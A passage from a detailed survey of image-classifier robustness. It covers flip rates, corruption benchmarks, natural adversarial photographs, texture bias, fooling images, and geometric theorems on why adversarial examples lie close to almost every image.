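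The flip probability does not measure whether a prediction is correct or how the classes below the top one change. Hendrycks and Dietterich added a second measure that compares the five highest-ranked classes from frame to frame. Adding batch normalisation to VGG-19 lowered the mean flip rate from 66.9% to 65.1%, but the top five became slightly less stable. Bigger networks did better on both measures. ResNeXt-101, a wider variant of ResNet, had a mean flip rate of 43.2%.

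Training methods had mixed results. Five epochs of Zheng and colleagues' stability training reduced ResNet-50's mean flip rate only from 58% to 57%. Adversarial logit pairing lowered a ResNet-50's flip probability by 41% in relative terms on a smaller version of ImageNet-P, but gave no consistent gain on Gu and colleagues' videos. Other researchers had already broken it as a defence against adversarial examples, so a method can make predictions much more stable on average while doing little for the worst case.

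Vision transformers also change their predictions under mild edits. In *Prune-and-Merge* (2026), rotating the image changed the prediction of the small ViT-Tiny 18.6% of the time and that of the larger ViT-Base 4.7% of the time. These rates are not directly comparable with those from ImageNet-P, which uses sequences of edits rather than single edits.

### Stronger corruption

ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published alongside ImageNet-P, tests accuracy on images with damage that is often easy to see. It applies 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur, frost, fog and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity each. The corruption error for one type is the sum of the network's error rates at the five levels, divided by the same sum for AlexNet. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over all 15 types. ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7%.

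Most of ResNet-50's apparent improvement over AlexNet on corrupted images comes from its better accuracy on clean images. Gaussian noise raises AlexNet's error rate by 45 points, from 43.5% to 88.6%, and ResNet-50's by 47 points, from 23.9% to about 71%. Averaged over all the corruptions, ResNet-50's increase in error was 105% of AlexNet's. Gu and colleagues objected to comparing networks by their increase in error, because a more accurate network starts with more correct predictions that can become wrong.

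Scores have improved a great deal since, partly through methods that need no new training. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* recomputed batch normalisation's stored averages from the corrupted images, which lowered ResNet-50's mCE to 62.2%. The leaderboard *Domain Adaptation on ImageNet-C* lists 22% for EfficientNet-L2, a large convolutional network that a 2021 method adapted to the corrupted data. Both methods need a supply of images with the same kind of corruption. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 19.6 without such adaptation, for a vision transformer with seven billion weights that learned from unlabelled images. If that score follows the usual formula, it corresponds to an error rate of roughly 15% on the corrupted images.

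It is less clear that these networks cope better with unfamiliar damage. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out that web image collections already contain blurred and heavily compressed pictures, so most of ImageNet-C's corruptions are no longer new to networks trained on them. Scores on ImageNet-C are also approaching their limit. Li and colleagues designed six new distortions that should be unfamiliar even to these networks, and also tested people in a laboratory. The best models matched or outperformed the best human observers, whereas in 2019 Hendrycks and Dietterich had called supposedly superhuman classifiers "decidedly subhuman". These results measure accuracy on distorted images, however, and a network with high accuracy can still switch between classes from one frame to the next.

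### Networks that classify whole clips

Some networks give a whole clip a single label, such as "playing the violin", which should make them less sensitive to isolated bad frames. Suppose a network averages the class scores of 16 frames, and the correct class leads by 2 in each. If one frame is corrupted and puts a wrong class ahead by 20, the correct class still leads by (15 × 2 − 20)/16, or about 0.6, on average. The clip's label would change only if that frame put the wrong class ahead by more than 30. A majority vote over frames would remove that risk, but it would ignore how confident the network was in each frame.

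Averaging gives no such protection against a faint perturbation in every frame. If the perturbation lowers the lead by slightly more than 2 in each frame, the label changes, just as it would for a single image. Under the linear account of adversarial examples, clips might even be more vulnerable than single images. Sixteen frames contain 16 times as many values as one, so a calculated perturbation's advantage over a random one would grow from a factor of 388 to about 1,550. Tanay and Griffin's objection applies here too, since neighbouring frames mostly repeat the same content and the correct score can also grow with the number of values.

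Networks that learn how to combine frames are harder to reason about, because they may give one frame much more weight than the others. *DINOv3* gives indirect evidence of how much the choice of frames matters. Eight image and video models classified videos first from one clip, then by averaging the probabilities from several clips. On three datasets of human-action videos, averaging changed accuracy by between −0.3 and +2.0 percentage points. The choice of clip therefore had little effect on overall accuracy, but many individual predictions could still have changed, with some becoming correct and others becoming wrong.

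### How tracking bridges brief misses

Detectors in dashcams, traffic monitors and security cameras commonly process each frame separately, and they can miss an object for a frame or two while it remains in plain view. Many systems therefore track objects between frames, often with a Kalman filter, which estimates an object's position, size and motion from earlier frames and predicts where its box should be next. When the detector misses the object, the system shows the predicted box.

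In *ALBIREO*, Taherin, Cano and colleagues (2026) describe a system that keeps an object's box through brief missed detections, which they call "detector flicker". They designed it mainly to save energy by skipping frames. When the detector runs but finds no match for a tracked object, the system keeps the object's box for at most two such frames in a row, provided that the last real detection had a confidence of at least 0.5. They tested the system with two convolutional detectors and one transformer on 200 dashcam clips labelled at five frames per second.

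On 56% to 61% of the frames on which the detector ran, at least one tracked object had no match. A street scene contains many objects, and some of the unmatched ones had presumably left the picture or moved behind something, so this is not the rate at which detectors miss visible objects. The effect of bridging on accuracy is better evidence that real misses are common. Taherin and colleagues measured accuracy by average precision, which counts a box as correct if it overlaps the true one enough. With the YOLO26x detector, bridging raised the score from 0.577 to 0.617, slightly above the 0.609 for running the detector alone on every frame.

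A finished system can therefore look steadier than the network inside it. In Taherin and colleagues' evaluation, a predicted box keeps the confidence score of the last real detection, so the score does not show that the detector has just failed. If the box is close enough to the object, it counts as a success. Measuring the detector's own stability requires examining its raw output.

Bridging also works only over short gaps. When Taherin and colleagues allowed it for up to five or eight frames instead of two, accuracy fell because boxes remained after they were no longer correct. Even two frames at five per second last 0.4 seconds, and a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels more than five metres in that time. A pedestrian who steps sideways during the gap will not be where the filter predicts, and Taherin and colleagues make no safety guarantees for their system. Tracking cannot help with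 an object that the detector misses from the start, because there is no earlier box to continue.

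## Familiar objects misclassified in unaltered or plainly recognisable images, 2014 to 2026

Most of the tests described so far change an image slightly. Networks also misclassify unaltered images of objects that a person recognises at once, such as a photograph of an overturned school bus. These errors help to explain unstable predictions because they indicate how well a network classifies images unlike its training photographs and which parts of an image it relies on.

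### Familiar objects in unusual poses

Engstrom and colleagues rotated flat images, whereas Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, rotated 3D objects. They bought detailed 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, such as a school bus, a fire truck and a traffic light, each from a different ImageNet class. They used graphics software to draw each model on a plain background, setting its pose with three angles and three coordinates. The main network they tested was Inception-v3, which had an accuracy of 77% on ImageNet.

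The network correctly classified 83% of the rendered pictures that showed objects in views common in ImageNet, so neither the artificial look nor the missing road can explain many errors. Alcorn and colleagues then sampled poses at random. For the median object, the network was correct in only 3.09% of these poses, and its wrong predictions covered 990 of the 1,000 classes. However, the random poses included objects far from the camera, and most of the correct predictions were for nearby ones. A person may therefore also be unable to recognise some of the misclassified pictures.

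In a second experiment, closer to a test of stability, Alcorn and colleagues took 100 correctly classified poses of each object and changed one of the six numbers that define the pose at a time, trying 100 random values for each. The smallest rotation that caused an error was typically 8.02 degrees for tipping the object forwards or backwards, 9.17 degrees for tilting it sideways and 10.31 degrees for turning it about its vertical axis. A horizontal shift of two pixels could also be enough. These figures are medians, and 100 random values can miss a smaller change that also causes an error.

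The errors carried over to other networks. AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 had got wrong with high confidence, but this figure overstates the effect because AlexNet also misclassified 99.67% of random poses. ResNet-50 chose the same wrong class as Inception-v3 for 27.7% of the poses, which is better evidence of a shared weakness because chance would produce far fewer matches with 1,000 classes.

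Training on the unusual poses helped only with the objects used in training. AlexNet's error rate on random poses of the 30 training objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but for seven other objects from the same classes it was still 89.2%. With one 3D model per class, the network could learn little about how fire trucks in general look from below. Alcorn and colleagues, like Azulay and Weiss, partly attributed the misclassifications to photographers' habits.

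### Photographs selected because a network failed

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a test set of 7,500 real photographs that networks misclassify. The photographs come from 200 ImageNet classes, chosen so that confusing any two would be a serious error. The researchers downloaded labelled pictures from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist and ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each. They discarded a picture if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class a probability above 15%. They then limited how often any one confusion could appear and picked clear pictures by hand. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 photographs. Filtering with the networks left 8,925, limiting repeated confusions left 1,452, and they chose 80 of those.

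A test set containing only photographs that a particular network misclassified will give that network a very low score. Suppose networks A and B each misclassify 10% of a large collection, and a test keeps only the photographs that A got wrong. A scores zero, while B scores 90% if its errors are unrelated to A's and 50% if it also misclassifies half of those photographs. A's score therefore doesn't measure how often it fails in ordinary use, and B's score depends on how many errors it shares with A.

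| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.77% |
| VGG16 | 2.63% |
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.17% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.05% |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on about 14 million images | 11.41% |
| Res2Net-152, a modified residual network | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base, a vision transformer | 28.2% |

On ordinary photographs from the same 200 classes, accuracy is usually at least 90%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people reach about 90% on ImageNet-A. AlexNet and VGG16 were not used to filter the images and have no residual blocks, so their low scores are the main evidence that different designs share many of the errors. The 28.2% for DeiT-base was the best result in the paper's 2021 version, but it predates much larger networks and does not indicate how well the best ones perform in 2026.

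Training methods that help on other tests did little on ImageNet-A. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 1.68%, slightly below the ordinary one. Further training on 80% of ImageNet-A left accuracy on the remaining 20% below 2%, so the photographs do not seem to share one simple peculiarity that a network could learn.

### Misleading backgrounds

A training label applies to the whole photograph, so a network can learn to use anything that tends to appear with the object. If snow appears in 60% of shovel photographs and 2% of all others, its presence raises the odds of "shovel" thirtyfold. A network that uses this clue will classify more training images correctly, but it may also label a snowy picture "shovel" when there is no shovel in it.

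Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate photographs and reported that networks associated snow with shovels, feeders with hummingbirds, wood with nails and leafy branches with capuchin monkeys. The predictions for different frames of a swimming alligator included "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel".

Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, found similar errors in ViT-3B, a vision transformer with three billion weights. It classified a desk with a monitor and a mouse as a desktop computer, although no computer was visible. To look for causes, they retrieved the ten training images most similar to a misclassified one. For a picture wrongly classified as a dishwasher, eight of the ten showed cluttered dishes and no machine. For a hammer classified as a shovel, all ten showed shovels standing upright outdoors. The hammer was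 also standing upright outdoors, unlike every other hammer in the validation images.

These explanations of individual errors are plausible, but they do not prove that the background was the cause. A stronger test is to photograph or render the same objects against different backgrounds. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes ObjectNet, a test set whose makers controlled background, rotation and viewpoint in this way. Backgrounds can mislead a network, but they do not do so in every test. *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (Dodge and Karam, 2017) reports a 2016 study by Kheradpisheh and colleagues in which the best networks matched people on objects with arbitrary backgrounds and rotations.

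### Shape against texture

Even when a network relies on the object itself, it may use different features from a person. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made pictures that combine the shape of one class with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the local patterns of another. People saw each of 1,280 such pictures for 300 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories.

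Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Answers that matched neither were common because many of the pictures were hard to recognise.

Training could reverse convolutional networks' preference for texture. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the ImageNet training images in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images classified by shape rather than texture 81% of the time. It was also more accurate than the usual network on most kinds of distorted image, but its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for the usual network. Training on both kinds of image and then again on ordinary ones raised this to 76.7%. On ImageNet-A, however, training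 with repainted images improved accuracy by only 0.13 percentage points.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the original finding. They point out that the "texture" often contained recognisable parts of objects, such as pieces of chairs, and covered the background as well as the object, which strengthened the texture signal. Human participants also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

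Burgert and colleagues weakened one feature at a time, rather than setting two against each other, and measured how much accuracy remained. They disturbed the overall shape by cutting the picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up local shapes, such as a wheel or an ear. They reduced the texture with a smoothing filter that preserves edges, and removed the colour by converting the picture to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the altered pictures. The table gives their accuracy as a share of accuracy on the originals.

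| Classifier | Overall shape disturbed | Local shape disturbed | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP, a transformer trained on captioned images | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

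The older ResNet-50's accuracy fell far more when images lost local shape than when they lost texture. But the two treatments were not equally strong. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, a nearly identical smoothing filter left 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. Shuffling also creates new edges between the pieces. Comparing the columns therefore doesn't settle which feature matters most.

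Comparisons within a column are safer. When texture was reduced, the older ResNet-50 lost about 20% of its accuracy and people lost about 2%, so this network depended on texture more than people do. The disagreement is also partly about definitions. Geirhos and colleagues counted a picture filled with many small bottles as bottle texture, whereas Burgert and colleagues would count each bottle's outline as local shape. Both sets of results fit a network that relies on small details and uses their arrangement less than a person does. Training matters a great deal, since the modern recipe more than doubled the accuracy that the same ResNet-50 design kept after the 6 by 6 shuffle.

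People can recognise damaged pictures at a glance. Dodge and Karam showed eight people blurred or noisy pictures for 100 milliseconds, too briefly for an eye movement. The participants were far more accurate than VGG16, GoogLeNet and ResNet50 trained on clean pictures. Training on distorted pictures brought the networks close to human accuracy, except at the strongest distortions. On Li and colleagues' distortions, the best models of 2025 did not lag behind people.

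### Confident answers for images that mean nothing

Networks can also make the opposite error and classify an image that people cannot recognise as a familiar object. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced such images with an evolutionary algorithm. It repeatedly alters an image at random and keeps the new version if the network gives some class a higher probability than it gave that class for any earlier image. For LeNet, trained on MNIST, fewer than 50 rounds produced images like television static that the network classified as digits with at least 99.99% confidence.

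AlexNet was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 rounds, the median confidence over the 1,000 ImageNet classes was 21.59%, although confidence reached 99% or more for 45 of them. Nguyen and colleagues then used formulas that compute each pixel's colour from its position, which tend to give symmetrical and repeated patterns. After 5,000 rounds, the median confidence was 88.11%. Many of the patterns contained a feature typical of the class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball. In many images, removing some copies of a repeated element slightly lowered the confidence, which again suggests that the network relied on local details and made little use of how they fitted together.

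High confidence is possible because the softmax function only compares class scores with one another. It does not measure whether the image resembles anything in the training set. If one class leads each of the other 999 by a margin m, its probability is

1 / (1 + 999 · e⁻ᵐ).

When one class's score leads the others by about 11.5, the network gives that class a probability of 99%, whether the image shows a baseball or only a pattern of red stitches. Nguyen and colleagues similarly explain the failure by the size of the region that a network assigns to a class. This region can be much larger than the part that real photographs of the class occupy, so an image can lie deep inside it but far from every such photograph.

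Adding a class for meaningless images and retraining did not help LeNet, which the evolutionary algorithm could still fool with 99.99% confidence after 15 rounds. For AlexNet, the median confidence of newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. However, the retrained AlexNet had partly learned to detect the method used to draw the images, and it also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made with the same kind of formula into the new class.

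Hendrycks and colleagues also built ImageNet-O, a set of 2,000 photographs that ResNet-50 classified with high confidence even though they show things outside the 1,000 classes it was trained on. They tested whether low confidence could separate these from ordinary ImageNet photographs, using a score for which guessing gives about 17% and perfect separation 100%. ResNet-50 scored 16.2%. A low score was likely because the photographs were chosen for its high confidence, but DeiT-base also scored only 24.8%.

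### Which of the remaining errors are real

Some apparent errors are correct answers that the test set counts as wrong. A picture may contain two objects but have one label, or the label itself may be wrong. Vasudevan and colleagues therefore checked all 676 apparent errors that ViT-3B made on about 20,000 ImageNet validation images for which experts had already listed several acceptable labels. A panel of five reviewed the errors, debating disagreements and sometimes searching the web for evidence. For one picture, they identified the bridge behind a yellow car to work out which city's taxis to compare it with.

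For 298 of the 676 images, the panel decided that the model's prediction was correct or unclear, or that the original label was at fault. The paper takes its title from one of these images, an unbaked bagel labelled "dough" that the model classified as "bagel". The other 378 were errors. The panel called an error major if a person who understood the class definitions would find it obviously wrong, such as "jigsaw puzzle" for pieces of dough.

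| | ViT-3B | Greedy Soups |
|---|---|---|
| Errors after review | 378 | 249 |
| Accuracy after review | 97.9% | 98.6% |
| Major errors, as a share of errors | 40.7% | 35.7% |
| Confusions between similar classes | 64.0% | 69.1% |
| Object outside the 1,000 classes, mistaken for a similar class | 14.3% | 10.4% |
| Misleading surroundings or an unrelated object | 13.8% | 12.9% |
| Unusual example of its class | 7.9% | 7.6% |

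Greedy Soups is a second, slightly more accurate model. Multiplying its error rate by its share of major errors gives plainly wrong answers for about 0.5% of the images, compared with about 0.9% for ViT-3B. The difference between the two models' shares of major errors, 40.7% and 35.7%, could be due to chance. On a subset of 1,000 images, both models were more accurate than the best human labeller, who scored 97.4%. The human was more accurate than Greedy Soups on objects (99.0% against 98.8%) but less accurate on animals and other organisms, where telling similar species apart takes special knowledge.

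Both models date from 2022. Greedy Soups was 90.9% accurate by the usual measure, which uses one label per image, and the best undefended network in Bunzel's compilation of July 2026 reached 91.0%. Accuracy has hardly changed, but it doesn't measure whether the share of major errors has changed, because it treats the unbaked bagel and the jigsaw puzzle the same.

Vasudevan and colleagues also made a test set, ImageNet-M, from 68 images on which at least three of four strong models, including ViT-3B, made major errors. Because of this selection, ViT-3B gets none right, while most older networks, going back to AlexNet, get between 10 and 25 right. The best network not used in the selection, a version of the image-and-text model CoCa with further training on ImageNet, gets 42 right.

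## Why an error can lie close to almost every image, 2016 to 2026

A network may misclassify only 2% of photographs, yet a small, calculated perturbation can change its prediction for almost any of the other 98%. This is possible because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, even a tiny region of errors can lie close to nearly every image. From 2016 onwards, researchers worked out when this happens, and some asked whether any classifier could avoid it.

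### Noise and the distance to a flat boundary

Suppose the decision boundary near an image is flat and lies at a distance r. Gaussian noise changes every value of the image independently, with standard deviation σ. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across it. That part is a single random number with standard deviation σ, however many values the image has, and the network makes an error when it exceeds r. If Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below t, the error rate is μ = Φ(−r/σ), and therefore

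r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33 and the boundary is 0.23 from the image. In a 224 by 224 colour image, the noise as a whole has a typical length of 0.1 × √150,528, or about 39. So the nearest error is about 167 times closer to the image than a typical noisy copy is, although the network classifies 99% of those copies correctly.

As the error rate in noise falls, the boundary moves away from the image only slowly. It is 0.31 away at an error rate of one in a thousand and 0.48 away at one in a million. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, calculate that even with very strong noise (σ = 0.6), the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ for the boundary to be more than 5 away.

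Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, had already proved that in d dimensions, the distance to a flat boundary along a random direction is typically about √d times the shortest distance. They also considered an attacker who can search freely within m randomly chosen dimensions, for whom the distance is about √(d/m) times the shortest. With 1% of the dimensions, the attacker needs a perturbation only ten times the minimum, which may still be too faint to see.

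Fawzi and colleagues' proof also covers curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough, which they measure by the largest ball that can touch the boundary from either side without crossing it. The condition is strict. If the boundary is 1.3 away and the attacker is limited to 1% of the dimensions, the ball's radius must be at least about 650, while an entirely black image and an entirely white one are only 388 apart. They nevertheless report that their estimates were very accurate for several trained networks.

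### How closely trained networks follow the formula

Ford and colleagues tested the formula on five networks: three versions of a WideResNet for CIFAR-10 and two of Inception for ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network made errors 1% of the time. They then used projected gradient descent, the method used in adversarial training, to search for the nearest error. Most images lay close to the line the formula predicts. The adversarially trained network deviated most, and its errors were farther away than predicted.

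At σ = 0.08, the network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of one panda photograph as "miniature poodle". The formula puts the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong class found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. The formula can therefore be roughly right about the distance to one wrong class even when another is much closer.

A theorem about Gaussian noise gives a related result for any classifier, whatever the shape of its boundary. If the classifier is wrong on a share μ of an image's noisy copies, at least half of those copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The median distance from a copy to the nearest error reaches this upper limit when the boundary is flat, and it came close to the limit for all five networks.

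The theorem covers the noisy copies but not the original image. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier is right about every image within 5.71 of a certain photograph and wrong about every image farther away. Noise with σ = 0.1 has a length of about 5.54, and this length varies so little that only 1% of the noisy copies are more than 5.71 from the photograph. A typical noisy copy is about 0.17 from an error, as the theorem requires, but the photograph itself is 5.71 from one, where the formula for a flat boundary would give 0.23. No theorem about noise alone could therefore establish that errors lie close to clean photographs, which is a finding about trained networks.

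MNIST is an exception. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network resisted small perturbations, but its accuracy under noise with σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. The adversarially trained network seems to have learned to compare pixel values with a threshold, which removes small changes but not large ones, so its output is far from linear.

The link between noise and distance offers a simple way to test defences. Several defences that only hid their gradients from attackers did not improve accuracy on noisy images, so a noise test would have exposed them. Removing the errors is harder. A WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

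### Two spheres and a network with no visible errors

Photographs have no exact mathematical description, so *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) uses artificial data that has one. Each data point lies at random on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. The spheres have radii of 1 and 1.3, and the network has to classify each point by which sphere it is on.

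A fully connected ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones. A search using projected gradient descent still found errors. Each step of the search returned the point to its own sphere, so every error found still belonged to its original class. The average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error found was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

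A simpler network makes it possible to follow how this happens. It rotates the input, squares each of the 500 coordinates, multiplies each square by a learned coefficient and adds the results. If the sum is above 1, it classifies the input as "outer". It classifies every point correctly only if every coefficient is between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1.

Suppose instead that 250 coefficients are 0.4 and 250 are 1.2, so all of them are wrong. A random point on the inner sphere has about half of its squared length in each group, and its sum is about 0.8, which is below 1. On the outer sphere, the sum is about 1.35, which is above 1. A point on the inner sphere is misclassified only if at least three quarters of its squared length is in the second group, which happens for fewer than one random point in 10¹⁵. But turning a typical point by 15 degrees, which moves it 0.26, is enough to reach that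 threshold.

When Gilmer and colleagues trained this network on a million points, it too made no errors in 20 million tests, although well over half of its coefficients were outside the correct range. With unlimited new training points, it learned a perfect solution. In another run, they started training from a perfect solution and could find errors again after 1,000 steps. Training reduces the average loss, and in this case it did so while making the network worse on rare points.

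They also proved a limit for any classifier of the spheres. If it misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n.

For an error rate of 1% and 500 dimensions, the average distance from a point on the sphere to the nearest error is at most 0.10. The proof starts from the region of a given size that is farthest, on average, from the rest of the sphere, which is a cap around one pole. In high dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface lies near its equator, wherever one places the pole. Even a cap with 1% of the surface must therefore reach almost to the equator, close to nearly every other point. Doubling the average distance from 0.10 to 0.21 would require cutting the error rate from one in 100 to about one in 600,000.

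Sixty trained networks of three designs came close to this limit whenever their error rate was large enough to measure. One had eight layers and 29 million weights, but its errors were about as close as those of the simple network at the same error rate. On this data, more depth or size helps only by reducing the number of errors.

Errors are still avoidable under this limit. A rule that classifies a point as "outer" when its distance from the centre exceeds 1.15 is always right and withstands any perturbation shorter than 0.15. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) also constructs a robust classifier for the spheres, using the distances between data points.

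Gilmer and colleagues checked whether a similar limit could hold for MNIST, whose images are not spread evenly like points on a sphere. They placed a flat boundary across the direction in which the digits vary most, so that it cut off 1% of them. The average distance from a digit to the region beyond the boundary was 6.59. The average distance to an error was only 1.3 for an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, and an estimated 5.0 for Mądry and colleagues' network, which had an error rate of 1.4%. A network could therefore be much more stable on MNIST without making fewer errors. A flat boundary across a direction in which digits hardly vary cut off only 0.01% of them but lay an average of 0.084 away. Tanay and Griffin blamed this kind of boundary for adversarial examples.

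### Theorems that cover every classifier

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, went further and looked for limits that hold for any classifier, without assuming a particular error rate. They treat an image with n values between 0 and 1 as a point in an n-dimensional cube. Each class has a probability density, and U is its highest value, where 1 means that the class is spread evenly over the whole cube. For any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube, a random image is either misclassified or within an ℓ2 distance ε of an error with a probability of at least

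1 − U · exp(−2πε²)/(2πε).

The reasoning is similar to that for the spheres. The other classes together occupy at least half of the cube, and nearly every point in a high-dimensional cube lies close to any region that large. With U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is 99.97%. In a 224 by 224 colour image, a perturbation of norm 1 can be too faint to see.

The guarantee depends on U, however. Suppose a class is spread evenly but each of the 150,528 values can take only half of its range. The class then fills 1/2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ of the cube, and U is 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸, which has more than 45,000 digits. The formula then guarantees an error only within a distance of about 129, a third of the way from black to white. Photographs are far more restricted, since neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. If they lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the cube, U is infinite and the theorem gives no limit on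 the distance to an error. Shafahi and colleagues reply that one can first add slight noise to the images, which gives the class some volume, but U can still be enormous.

The choice of norm also matters. For the cube, the theorem gives very weak bounds on ℓ∞ perturbations, including those of size 4/255 and 8/255 used in the usual robustness tests.

Shafahi and colleagues showed that the number of pixels does not by itself determine robustness. They proved that replacing every pixel of an MNIST digit with a b by b block of identical pixels multiplies both the fundamental limit in the ℓ2 norm and the image's own ℓ2 norm by b. This agrees with Tanay and Griffin's experiment on enlarged digits. They also compared CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values per image, with MNIST digits enlarged to 3,136 values. The CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable, even after adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues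 suggested that varied, complex images have a lower limit. This is plausible, but the comparison measured trained networks, not the limit itself. They concluded that the question in their title is "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the norm and the permitted size of the change.

### What photographs and human vision imply

These theorems can also be correct without explaining why photographs have adversarial examples. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) points out that the photographs of a class may be a tiny part of all the inputs that a network assigns to it. Most of those inputs may lie near the boundary, as the geometry requires, while the photographs are far from it.

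*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that if a robust classifier exists for some data, at least one class must be concentrated, meaning that nearly all of its images occupy a tiny share of the available volume. If no change smaller than ε alters the prediction for an image, the image must lie at least ε inside its class's region, and in high dimensions a thin outer layer contains almost all of a region's volume. For example, shrinking the radius of a ball in 150,528 dimensions by a thousandth leaves about 10⁻⁶⁵ of its volume.

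Human vision is a reason to believe that photographs are concentrated in this way. If people classify photographs accurately and give the same answers after changes of 4/255, photographs must violate some assumption of any theorem that rules out such a classifier. This evidence is incomplete because nobody can calculate the gradient of a person's visual system, so nobody can search for the most harmful perturbation as thoroughly as for a network.

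Researchers have also tried to measure the limit from the images. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) searched for a region that contains a small, fixed share of the images and has as few other images as possible nearby. A classifier that made errors only in that region would fail under attack only on the images in or near it. The paper found a large gap between the best robust networks and the limit in most of its tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

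*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) used a better search to find a region for CIFAR-10 that, together with everything within 8/255 of it, held 6.3% of the images. The region found by an earlier search, expanded in the same way, held 18.1%. The geometry of the data thus appears to permit a robust accuracy of 93.7%, but the leader on RobustBench in April 2026 had 73.71%.

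The classifier behind the 93.7% is hypothetical. Building it requires knowing the correct label of every image, and there may be no training method that can find it. The errors of real classifiers also tend to involve ambiguous images. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) therefore restricts the search to regions where people disagree about the labels, which can only lower the estimate. Even so, these measurements make it unlikely that the geometry of photographs alone explains why networks fail. Later proofs put conditions on the network instead of the data.

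### The proposal that a network's classes have too many dimensions

In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues proposed that the important number of dimensions is that of the set of all inputs a network assigns to a class with a probability above 90%, rather than that of the image or the photographs. This set includes images that mean nothing to a person. If it extends in nearly every direction, they argue, any image will be close to it. The idea is similar to Nguyen and colleagues' explanation of why networks confidently classify static and abstract patterns.

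To sample the set, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the class's probability passes the threshold. They then calculate the variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on of the samples along perpendicular directions, and from these the participation ratio:

(sum of all λ)² / (sum of all λ²)

If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. If they vary in just two directions, with variances of 9 and 1, the ratio is 100/82, or about 1.2, because one direction has most of the variance.

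| Network | Participation ratio of photographs in a class | Participation ratio of the network's set | Values per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, undefended, CIFAR-10 | about 10 | about 3,060 | 3,072 |
| Most robust networks tested, CIFAR-10 | about 10 | about 250 | 3,072 |
| ResNet-50, undefended, ImageNet | about 20 | over 130,000 | 150,528 |
| CLIP, with captions such as "a photo of a bedroom" | about 20 | over 135,000 | 150,528 |

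For CLIP, they set a threshold on an image's similarity to a caption instead of on a class probability. A caption of random letters gave about the same result as a meaningful one. A second measure, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, also gave far higher figures for networks than for photographs. The figures for networks were still rising at a million samples, so they are lower limits.

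Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had sets with fewer dimensions, and random images lay farther from these sets. The same trends held on ImageNet. For a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, samples from the classes with the fewest dimensions looked like horses, dogs and deer. But the sets of a network with 43.21% robust accuracy still had participation ratios between about 1,400 and 3,000, so a network can become much more robust while its sets keep most of their dimensions.

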